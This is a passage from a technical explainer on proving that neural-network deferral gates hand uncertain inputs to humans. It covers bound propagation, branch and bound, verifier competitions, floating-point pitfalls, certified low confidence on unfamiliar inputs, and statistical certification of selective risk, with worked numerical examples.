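In the one-input network, with x between −0.3 and 0.3, this gives h1 ≤ 0.5·x + 0.15 and h2 ≤ −0.5·x + 0.15. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so h1 + h2 is at most 0.3. Logit A is therefore at most 1.2, which proves the claim without splitting the region.

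The network of Kwiatkowska and Zhang is harder. Ranges gave a gap of up to 1.68 on the square where x1 and x2 are within 0.06 of zero, too much to prove that a gate at 80% defers. Linear relaxation starts from the gap, 3·z3 + z4, and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain:

- z3 equals z1 + 3·z2, because the input to that ReLU is never negative.
- The input to z4 lies between −0.12 and 0.24, so z4 ≤ 0.67·(−z1 + 2·z2) + 0.08.
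- The gap is therefore at most 2.33·z1 + 10.33·z2 + 0.08.
- The inputs to z1 and z2 lie between −0.12 and 0.12, so z1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.06 and z2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.06.
- The gap is therefore at most 6.33·x1 − 4·x2 + 0.84.

The last expression is at most 1.46 on the square. This bound is closer to the true maximum of 1.32 but still above 1.386, so the result is again "unknown".

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses this kind of backward substitution and runs it on graphics processors. In the example, every neuron had a positive weight in the gap, so only upper bounds mattered. A neuron with a negative weight needs a lower bound, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. The α-CROWN part of the tool searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, adjusting them in small steps to improve the final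 bound.

### Branch and bound

When relaxation is not enough, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If the bound proves the property for a case, the verifier closes that case. Otherwise, it splits the case again.

In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network, one split, on the ReLU that produces z1, completes the proof. This ReLU is off when x1 + x2 is at most 0 and on when the sum is at least 0. If the ReLU is off, z1 is 0 and the gap equals 11·z2, which is at most 1.32. If it is on, z1 equals x1 + x2, and the same substitution as before gives a gap of at most 7.5·x1 − 2.83·x2 + 0.70, which is also at most 1.32 on the square. Since 1.32 is below 1.386, the system defers on the whole square.

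A verifier can split either the input region or the neurons. Halving each input range works well with a few inputs but poorly with the thousands in an image. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called PyRAT that splits inputs on small problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks. Only neurons whose inputs can be either positive or negative in the region need splitting. Once every such neuron is fixed as on or off, each case is a linear problem with an exact answer, which is why branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks.

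Splitting a neuron also adds information that the verifier should use to tighten the bound. Suppose it needs an upper bound on 4·x for x between −0.3 and 0.3, and a split has established that x is at most 0. The range alone gives 1.2. Since −x is at least 0 in this case, the verifier can add any positive multiple of it to 4·x and the upper bound stays valid. Adding 4·(−x) gives 0, which is the correct maximum. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to these multipliers, which the tool also optimises.

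α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that rule out combinations of values the real network cannot produce. For smaller networks it can also represent each neuron's on/off state as a variable that is 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. In 2025 its developers added a method that discards parts of a region already known to be safe. By their own account, this cut the problem size and running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

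### Why some checks do not finish

Each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this difficulty comes from the problem itself, not just from one method. They proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a question about a network.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". The goal is to find values that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when this example clause is false and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is the number of false clauses. Other neurons can check that each input is 0 or 1. A verifier that could always find an input with no false clauses, or prove that none exists,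 would solve 3-SAT, and nobody knows an algorithm that does so quickly in every case.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. A standard test set called ACAS Xu contains networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, so there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds per property.

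NP-completeness also explains why a counterexample is easier for others to check than a proof. Confirming a counterexample takes one run of the network. A proof may have to rule out millions of cases, and researchers do not expect that a short proof always exists.

### Results on larger networks

Afzal and colleagues ran their encoding on 8,870 benchmarks, which cover relaxed and strong robustness and several other properties. The networks classify handwritten digits, small photographs, German road signs and larger ImageNet photographs. The smallest has 512 ReLU neurons, and the largest, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and about 13 million nonlinear units. There are only 458 underlying pairs of a network and an input region, so the total must include the same pairs under different properties and thresholds.

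To compare encodings, they ran Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving, on each property written directly as constraints and then on the same property encoded as added layers. Marabou was faster with the added layers. α,β-CROWN with the same layers did better still, but part of that advantage comes from the tool rather than the encoding. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so the comparison covers only the three digit networks, which have at most 1,536 neurons. It does not show that added layers are faster than direct constraints on networks as large as VGG-16.

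Higher thresholds generally made relaxed robustness easier to verify, because the property then rules out fewer outputs and coarse bounds are more often sufficient. On the digit networks, the timeouts disappeared at high thresholds. Raising the threshold could therefore make a deferral proof easier, but coverage would fall.

Raising the confidence threshold made no difference on the road signs. At every threshold up to 98%, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 benchmarks and timed out on the other three. In one case, changing each pixel by at most 5/255 of the brightness range made the network classify an 80 km/h sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence. A confidence gate would have let the system act on that mistake. These networks also assigned 100% confidence to every unmodified test image, so their confidence was of little use as a signal of uncertainty.

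The results on VGG-16 are limited. At thresholds of 90% and 95%, the tool proved 7 of 18 benchmarks and timed out on the other 11. Many runs exceeded the graphics processor's 32 GB of memory and had to move to a slower machine. In one verified example, each pixel could change by only 0.00001, and the property ruled out a confident switch to one particular wrong class but not to any other.

### The state of the tools

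The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same problems, with time limits and machines of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT combines bounds with techniques from logical solvers. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021, most recently in July 2026.

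The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, according to Ladner and colleagues. Second place went to vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. A tool's total score is the sum of its scores on all benchmarks, each scaled so that the best tool receives 100. A tool that enters few benchmarks therefore ranks low even if it does well on them, so a lower-ranked tool may better suit an engineer's particular network.

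SuperSimple, one of the 2026 entries, came ninth with a basic method, ahead of four other tools. It first looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the violation while staying inside the region. If this fails, it tries linear relaxation with and without optimised slopes. It never splits the problem into cases.

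Most problems in the competition concern robustness, the accuracy of predictions or the safety of controllers, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about deferral. But one object-detection benchmark requires at least one detection to keep the correct class with confidence above a threshold when the image changes slightly, which resembles a limit on needless deferral.

### Reading a counterexample or a timeout

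A genuine counterexample to the formula may still not look like a mistake to a person. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied the counterexamples to ordinary robustness that α,β-CROWN finds in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. In one, the network read a slightly altered handwritten 0 as a 6, and the altered image does look like a 6. They called such cases false positives. Inspecting the counterexamples by eye, they found 79 false positives among the 695 for one digit network, compared with 35 among the 615 for a network that classifies photographs.

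The system should defer on an image that could be a 0 or a 6. If the network classifies it as a 6 with 95% confidence, the answer may be defensible, but the system has still acted on an uncertain label. The study did not report how confident the networks were on these ambiguous images, so it does not show how often a gate would have sent them to a human.

In the same experiments, timeouts increased quickly with network depth. With the larger of two input regions, α,β-CROWN timed out on 16 of 993 images for a digit network with two hidden layers, and on 231 of 840 for a network with six layers of the same width. Timeouts occur even on networks trained to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that, across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. For one of the networks, the rate was 14.3%.

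If the tool times out, it has neither proved nor disproved the property. The engineer can allow more time, choose a smaller region, or divide the region and see on which parts the tool can prove the property. If the network has only a few input variables, the gate can also defer by rule on the parts that remain undecided. This is less practical for images, because checking whether a new image lies in an undecided part may require comparing it with many separate regions.

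### How a "proved" answer can be wrong

Verifiers are large programs, and bugs in them can produce false counterexamples or false proofs. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed because the correct answer to a hard problem is usually unknown. When tools disagree in VNN-COMP, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof still earns points if no tool finds one.

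Two of the competition's benchmarks test for this directly. SAT ReLU turns 100 random 3-SAT puzzles into networks, half solvable and half not, so the organisers know every correct answer. SoundnessBench includes problems with a hidden counterexample that gradient-based search is unlikely to find. If a tool reports that the property holds in one of these problems, it must be wrong. Passing both benchmarks makes a bug less likely but can't rule one out on other networks.

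A user can run a similar check by feeding random inputs from the region through the network and comparing every neuron's value with the verifier's bounds. If a value falls outside its bounds, the verifier has a bug. The tool ACT has this check built in. Proof assistants give stronger protection because a framework such as TorchLean can express both the network and its proof in a form that a small trusted program checks.

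Some tools also report properties as proved without a formal proof. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation. Its developer calls its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they are not proofs. Two other tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A user should therefore find out which method produced a result before relying on it.

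Even a correct verifier can give a wrong answer about the deployed program, because most verifiers ignore the rounding that happens when computers store numbers with limited precision, as floating-point numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the available numbers near 0.8 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a confidence of 0.79999999 is stored as the same value as 0.8. If a gate acts when confidence is at least 0.8, a proof using real numbers would show that it defers on this input, but the deployed program acts.

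*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can use such differences. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs on which a trained network violated a robustness property that a complete verifier had reported as proved. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. Rounding can affect both the network's outputs and the verifier's calculations, so a bound that looks safe may be slightly too low.

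The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by up to a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could prove the original property while another received credit for a counterexample to the loosened version. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise tools that reported a proof. Results very close to a boundary can still depend on the software and processor that run the network.

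For a deferral gate, an engineer can allow for rounding error by proving the property with a margin. If rounding can change the gap by at most e, the proof should show that the gap stays below 1.386 − e. In the one-input network, the gap on the original region is at most 1.2, which leaves a margin of 0.186, far more than the rounding error of a few additions and multiplications. A network with many layers needs its own bound on e, and that bound must hold for the order in which the deployed hardware performs the operations. The verifier must also round its calculations in the safe direction. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool, but in 2026 they limited this to runs on ordinary processors.

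## Proving low confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Local checks around labelled examples cover only inputs that closely resemble known data, which make up a tiny part of the input space. For example, each image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1. If a verifier proved a property around all 60,000 training images, allowing each pixel's brightness to change by up to 0.3 in either direction, these regions would together contain less than one part in 10¹⁶⁹ of all possible images. Most of the remaining images are meaningless noise, but they also include letters, smudges and digits from a faulty scanner.

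Deferral matters most on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data give little evidence of the network's accuracy on them, while a person may still recognise what the image shows. A confidence gate would work well if confidence fell as inputs became less familiar, but ordinary ReLU networks do not guarantee this.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident in almost every direction away from its data. For example, the one-input network from the check by hand has logits 4·|x| and 0, so its confidence is 60% at x = 0.1 and 98% at x = 1. At x = 10 the logits differ by 40, and the confidence falls short of 100% by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly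 100%. The confidence is this high whether or not the training data contained anything near 10.

The general proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and that every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The logit with the highest rate exceeds the others by a growing margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

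The theorem requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the same region. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's two-input network violates this condition. When x1 is negative and larger in absolute value than x2, z1 and z2 are both 0, so both logits are 0 and confidence stays at 50% at any distance. At (10, 0), however, the gap between the logits is 130. Hein and colleagues consider it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate the condition unless its output was constant.

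Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant before applying softmax, does not fix this. Dividing by 10 would move the point at which the one-input network reaches 80% confidence from 0.347 to 3.47, but its confidence would still approach 100% further out. Adding a gate that rejects uncertain inputs does not help either, because the network is confident on these unfamiliar inputs.

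The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. To see whether the problem still occurs with images, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

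If a network has only a few inputs, the gate can include a line of code that defers whenever any input is outside its range in the training data. This would guarantee deferral at x = 10, but not on noise images, whose pixels all have valid values, or on unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values.

Some classifiers avoid the problem by design. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum with one term per training example, and each term shrinks as the input moves away from its example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to 0 and the classes are about equally probable. Hein and colleagues derived a distance r from the nearest example that guarantees this. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K if

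r² ≥ (1/γ)·ln(α / ln(1 + K·ε))

where γ sets how quickly the terms shrink and α measures how much the weights of two classes can differ. For example, with two classes, γ = 1 and α = 4, confidence is at most 60% at every point more than 1.76 away from all the examples. A gate set at 80% would provably defer on this whole unbounded region, and no verifier is necessary.

In 2018, obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks was an open problem. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* later provided one by adding an estimate of how densely the training data cover each part of the input space. But according to *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, that technique gives no meaningful guarantee for unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

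### Training for a provable bound

Photographs of objects outside the known classes are harder to handle than noise. Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence by adding noise images to the training data, searching around each one for the input with the highest confidence, and penalising that confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise altered by this kind of search fell from 100% to 11.2%, and the error rate on ordinary test images did not rise. But on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, average confidence was 76.4% with or without the extra training. The method also doesn't prove that confidence is low near the noise images, because the search can miss a confident input.

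*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* replaces the attack with a calculation of ranges. Its method, GOOD, trains on equal numbers of familiar images and images from a large, varied collection. It applies the usual loss to familiar images. For each image from the large collection, it calculates a range containing every value each layer could produce if every pixel changed by up to ε. These ranges give an upper bound on the difference between each pair of logits, and the loss penalises the largest bound.

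Range calculations are often too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network, as the hand-worked examples showed. Here, training adjusts the weights to lower the calculated bound itself, so it tends to produce networks for which the calculation is tighter.

The bounds on the differences between logits then give a bound on confidence. If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9·e^−0.5), or 15.5%. The test that uses only the gap between the two highest logits would give a bound of 62%, because it leaves out the other eight classes' terms in the softmax sum.

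In one example, a network trained with GOOD on CIFAR-10 receives a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The calculation proves that confidence stays below 22.7% for every image within 0.01 of the photograph at each pixel, so a gate set at 80% would defer on all of them. A network trained with Outlier Exposure, which lowers confidence only on the unfamiliar images themselves, has low confidence on the original photograph but becomes overconfident after a change of at most 0.01 per pixel.

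The paper measures the guarantees over whole collections of images with a guaranteed AUC, the probability that the network's confidence on a random familiar image is higher than the proven upper bound on its confidence around a random unfamiliar one. A value of 100% means the bounds separate the two groups perfectly. The value was 0 for every network trained without certified bounds.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, GOOD | Guaranteed AUC |
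|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 3.3% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 42.3% |

The guarantee is strong when the unfamiliar images look very different from the familiar ones, and weak otherwise. It almost disappears for letters, even though the network distinguishes unaltered letters from digits very well, averaging 27.1% confidence on letters and 98.4% on digits. Much of this loss is real, because an attack that changed pixels by up to 0.3, which is a large change, reduced the AUC from 99.0% to 53.8%. The remaining gap between 53.8% and the guaranteed 3.3% could come from loose bounds or from attacks that missed the worst inputs.

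On CIFAR-10, penalising the bound on every image from the large collection gave a higher guaranteed AUC than the table shows, 54.2%, but the AUC on unaltered images fell to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% after ordinary training. The collection still contained pictures from the ten familiar classes, so the penalty also lowered confidence on familiar images. The version in the table applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of images with the lowest penalties, which raises the AUC on unaltered images to 85.6%. But its guaranteed AUC is below 50%, so a familiar photograph usually receives a lower confidence than the bound around an unfamiliar one. A threshold high enough to be provably safe for most unfamiliar images would therefore make the gate defer on many familiar ones too.

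The loss of accuracy is small compared with that from certified robustness around familiar images. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* cites a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 71.2% for a network with certified robustness and 90.1% for its own. The difference is probably because GOOD constrains the network mainly around images it does not have to classify. But accuracy does not depend on confidence, so a network can stay accurate while its confidence on familiar images falls, which makes the gate defer more often. An engineer should therefore also measure coverage at the chosen threshold.

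*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) aims to certify bounds on a network's confidence around unfamiliar images and to fix overconfidence far from the training data. It reports almost no loss in accuracy or in detecting unfamiliar images that have not been altered.

A designer can make such bounds easier to prove by separating the detection of unfamiliar inputs from classification. A small network estimates the probability q that an input is familiar, and an ordinary classifier supplies probabilities for K classes. The system multiplies the classifier's probabilities by q and spreads the remaining 1 − q equally over the classes. Its confidence is therefore at most q + (1 − q)/K, whatever the classifier outputs. If a verifier proves that q stays below 0.1 in some region and there are ten classes, confidence there is below 19%. The verifier only has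 to analyse the small network. That network needs a design that keeps q low far from the training data, because q could otherwise approach 1 there for the reason Hein and colleagues identified.

These proofs apply only around the unfamiliar images that someone has checked. GOOD's results on collections outside its training data are evidence that similar images would also receive low confidence bounds, but they do not prove it for any unchecked image.

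### Properties of every pair of inputs

Properties defined over pairs of inputs cover the whole input space, so verifying them doesn't require a list of unfamiliar images. The 2024 definition by Athavale and colleagues applies to two close inputs when at least one has confidence above τ. The symmetric definition they introduced in 2026 applies only when both do.

The 2024 method uses Marabou to check two joined copies of a network. Athavale and colleagues tested it on four small networks with at most 50 neurons each. For one that classifies credit applicants as good or bad risks, they proved the property at thresholds above 0.75 and found counterexamples below 0.7. The proof holds even though this network is right only 71% of the time.

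The method approximates softmax with an error that grows with the number of classes, so to certify a confidence threshold, it must prove the property at a lower one. For n classes, the two thresholds differ by at most about (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. The soundness theorem also requires the lower threshold to be above 0.5, so no threshold can be certified with ten classes. For the COMPAS network, which has three classes, the approximation leaves the result on ethnicity unsettled between 0.969 and 0.999. The property holds above 0.999 and fails below 0.969, which is the real confidence of the counterexample found at a threshold of 0.99.

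The 2026 method tracks the difference between the two copies directly. Suppose x and x′ both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. The tool writes them as:

- x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b
- x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c

Here a, b and c can each take any value from −1 to 1. This form covers exactly the allowed pairs. The shared term cancels in the difference, leaving 0.05·b − 0.05·c, which is at most 0.1. If a layer multiplies its input by 4, each copy ranges from 0 to 4. Subtracting these ranges gives a bound of 4 on the difference, while tracking the shared term gives a bound of 0.4.

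A set of points defined by a centre and adjustable terms like these is a zonotope, and Athavale and colleagues call their version a differential halo zonotope. When a ReLU can be either on or off, the tool adds another term to cover the approximation error. For every pair of classes at the output, it checks whether one copy can favour the first class while the other copy favours the second, each by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 1.386 for a threshold of 80%. If this is impossible for every pair, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool looks for a real counterexample or splits the set and tries again.

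The table gives the lowest threshold at which the tool proved each property for ε = 0.001. Athavale and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.6 upwards, with a time limit of two hours.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | 2024 property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether law students pass the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.6 (1.3 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| Classifies particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
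| Advises aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| Recognises human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |

These distances are very small. The activity sensor readings are normalised to between −1 and 1, so 0.001 is one two-thousandth of their range. When ε was ten times larger, the tool proved the symmetric property at 0.9, timed out at 0.8 and 0.7, and found a counterexample at 0.6. For ACAS Xu, the proof covers only a selected part of the input space, and at a threshold of 0.6 it took 168,798 splits.

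A proof at a high confidence threshold holds trivially if no input reaches that threshold. Athavale and colleagues looked for inputs that reach it by running each network on the centres of their zonotopes. They found such inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so they could not rule out that the ACAS Xu results hold trivially.

*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the softmax approximation by using a network made of logic gates. Each gate has two inputs, and training selects which of the 16 possible operations, such as AND or XOR, it performs. Each class has its own block of output gates, and the network predicts the class with the most gates at 1. Confidence is that class's share of all the output gates at 1. For example, if a class has 30 gates at 1 and the only other class has 10, confidence is 75%.

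Every value in such a network is either true or false, so a standard logic solver can decide the property exactly. The inputs must also be true or false, so Kresse and colleagues divided each numerical feature into at most 20 steps. Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and classified personal records into two to five classes. For gender and for ethnicity, they searched for the lowest confidence threshold above which changing that attribute alone never changes the predicted class. They found it within eight hours for every network except most of the credit-risk networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

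They also checked whether any input could reach the thresholds they found. In the fairness experiments, at least one input always could. In the robustness experiments on income data, where numerical features could differ by four or five steps, no input reached the threshold in any of the two-class models. The property therefore held only because the networks were never that confident, and a gate set at that threshold would defer on every case.

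### Consistent but wrong

Even a proof that is not empty can allow confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. The one-input network always predicts class A, so no two inputs receive different classes and the symmetric property holds for every ε and τ. Suppose its training data lie between −1 and 1, and the correct class for every x above 5 is B. At x = 10 and nearby inputs, the network predicts A with almost 100% confidence, so the system acts on a wrong answer even though the property holds.

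The same can happen in a network that uses both classes. For example, the network with logits x and 0 satisfies the symmetric property for τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. If the correct class changed at x = 20, this network would be confidently wrong beyond that point, but the proof would remain valid because the property only limits how close together two inputs with conflicting confident answers can be. Inputs far from the data, where Hein and colleagues proved that confidence grows, can satisfy the property easily because the network often assigns the same class to large areas there.

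A proof of consistency is still useful for a deferring system because it shows that small changes to an input can't turn one confident answer into another. But the system must also have low confidence on inputs that the training data don't support, and proving this requires defining which inputs those are.

### Using an autoencoder to define what is familiar

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which proposed the use of specification networks, offers a definition that does not depend on a list of images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Training on familiar data teaches it to reconstruct similar inputs accurately. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that an input is unfamiliar. If r(x) is the reconstruction of x and d is the largest acceptable error, a deferral property could be:

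∀x: dist(x, r(x)) > d ⇒ conf(x) < τ

A verifier can analyse the autoencoder and the classifier together as one larger network. The low-confidence property covers every input with a large reconstruction error, including kinds of input that nobody thought to collect.

The main objection is that nobody has verified the autoencoder. If it reconstructs an unfamiliar input accurately, the property does not require the system to defer. For example, suppose the training data for Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network all have x2 = 0 and x1 between −1 and 1. An autoencoder that compresses each input to x1 and reconstructs it as (x1, 0) makes no errors on these data, but it also makes no error on an unfamiliar input such as (100, 0).

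With d = 1 and τ = 0.8, checking the property can expose some failures. The autoencoder reconstructs (0, 5) as (0, 0), an error of 5, and the classifier's confidence is above 99.999%. A verifier could report this input as a counterexample, showing the designer that the gate fails there. But the autoencoder reconstructs (10, 0) perfectly, although that input is ten times as far from the origin as any training example. The classifier is practically certain of its answer there too, and this doesn't violate the property.

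To verify the autoencoder, an engineer would have to specify which inputs it should reconstruct badly, but the autoencoder was supposed to make that specification of "unfamiliar" unnecessary. The engineer can instead test it on inputs known to be unfamiliar and measure how often it reconstructs them well enough that they pass as familiar. The guarantee of deferral then depends partly on an estimated error rate, even though the proof about the two networks is exact.

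## Statistical guarantees for a deferral threshold

The figure that matters most to users of a deferring system, how often it is wrong when it acts, also has to be estimated. A requirement that limits this figure to r looks like this:

P(class(X) ≠ Y, given that conf(X) ≥ τ) ≤ r

As in the definition of calibration, X is a random future case and Y is its correct label. The left side is the selective risk, which is the network's error rate on the cases where it acts. The weights determine the network's answer and confidence for every possible input, but not which inputs will arrive or what their correct labels will be. For example, the same network could have a selective risk of 1% in a hospital that uses one X-ray scanner and 20% in a hospital that uses another. A verifier therefore can't derive the selective risk from the weights alone, and someone has to collect labelled cases from the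 hospital in question to estimate it.

### From counted errors to a certificate

The engineer freezes the network and the gate, draws a random sample of labelled cases that played no part in training, and keeps the n cases on which the system acts. Let k be the number of errors among them. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate at which a system would make k or fewer errors in n cases with probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the true risk is no higher than this bound.

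If none of the n retained cases is an error, the bound r solves (1 − r)ⁿ = δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95% assurance. Certifying a risk below 5% then takes at least 59 retained cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. If one of the retained cases is an error, it takes 93. Certifying a risk below one in a million takes about three million retained cases without an error, so this method rarely suits systems whose mistakes must be extremely rare.

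These numbers include only cases on which the system acts. A gate with 10% coverage would need about 590 labelled cases to retain 59. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that estimates of selective risk become unstable at low coverage because so few cases are retained. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, which would require 738 error-free cases where Clopper-Pearson requires 59.

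The normal approximation is riskier. After five cases without an error, it gives an upper bound of 0%, which is too optimistic. *SIFT* (2026), which certifies a confidence threshold in the same way, recommends describing any result based on this approximation as asymptotic, meaning that it holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) proves this weaker kind of guarantee and warns readers not to present it as valid for a finite sample.

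Trying several thresholds on the same cases also weakens the assurance, because each attempt is another chance for a lucky sample to make the risk look lower than it is. The standard correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 thresholds, δ becomes 0.0025 and the number of error-free cases required rises from 59 to 117. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the alternative of choosing the threshold on one set of cases and certifying it on another. This avoids the correction but requires labels for both sets.

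Selecting a threshold with a guaranteed risk goes back to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Its algorithm repeatedly halves the range of candidates, so with 1,000 cases it computes only ten bounds and divides δ by ten. But the errors it counts at one step determine which threshold it tries next, so a cautious user would correct for every threshold the search could have reached.

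The cases must also be independent. In the ARDS study, the 414 X-rays came from only 115 patients, and errors on X-rays of the same patient tend to occur together. The network acted on about 328 of the X-rays and was wrong on roughly 28, which would give a Clopper-Pearson bound of about 12% if the cases were independent. But these 328 X-rays carry less information than X-rays of 328 different patients would, so the bound is not valid. Using one X-ray per patient would fix this but make the sample smaller.

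### Eleven language models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) applied the procedure to eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The uncertainty signal was verbalized confidence, a number that the model writes next to its answer. Calibration used 200 questions from each dataset, and testing used the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. Calibration and testing together gave 25,168 predictions across the eleven models.

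In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%. A certificate based on the original order could have rewarded a model for habitually picking the first option.

With a risk limit of 20% and 95% assurance, only three of the 22 pairs of a model and a task received a threshold.

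| Model and task | Coverage on test questions | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The gate had little effect in the first two rows, where the models were accurate enough to answer almost every question. On TruthfulQA, it lowered the error rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 21.5% to 14.2% by deferring more than half the questions. One deferred question was about the law on domestic violence. The model's answer was wrong, but its stated confidence was 90%. Recalibration lowered that to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%.

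At a risk limit of 10%, no pair received a threshold, largely because the calibration set has only 200 questions. With 20 candidate thresholds, about the average number of confidence levels per pair, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 8 errors and still be certified. The best error rate in the table, 8.1%, would produce about 16 errors. Certifying a model with that error rate at the 10% limit would take roughly 2,000 calibration questions.

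Chance also matters when a model's error count is near the limit. At 20%, the same calculation allows 24 errors. Gemma3-12B was wrong on 10.8% of the ARC test questions, or about 22 in 200, but it received no threshold. A calibration sample with a few more errors than expected would be enough to cause this.

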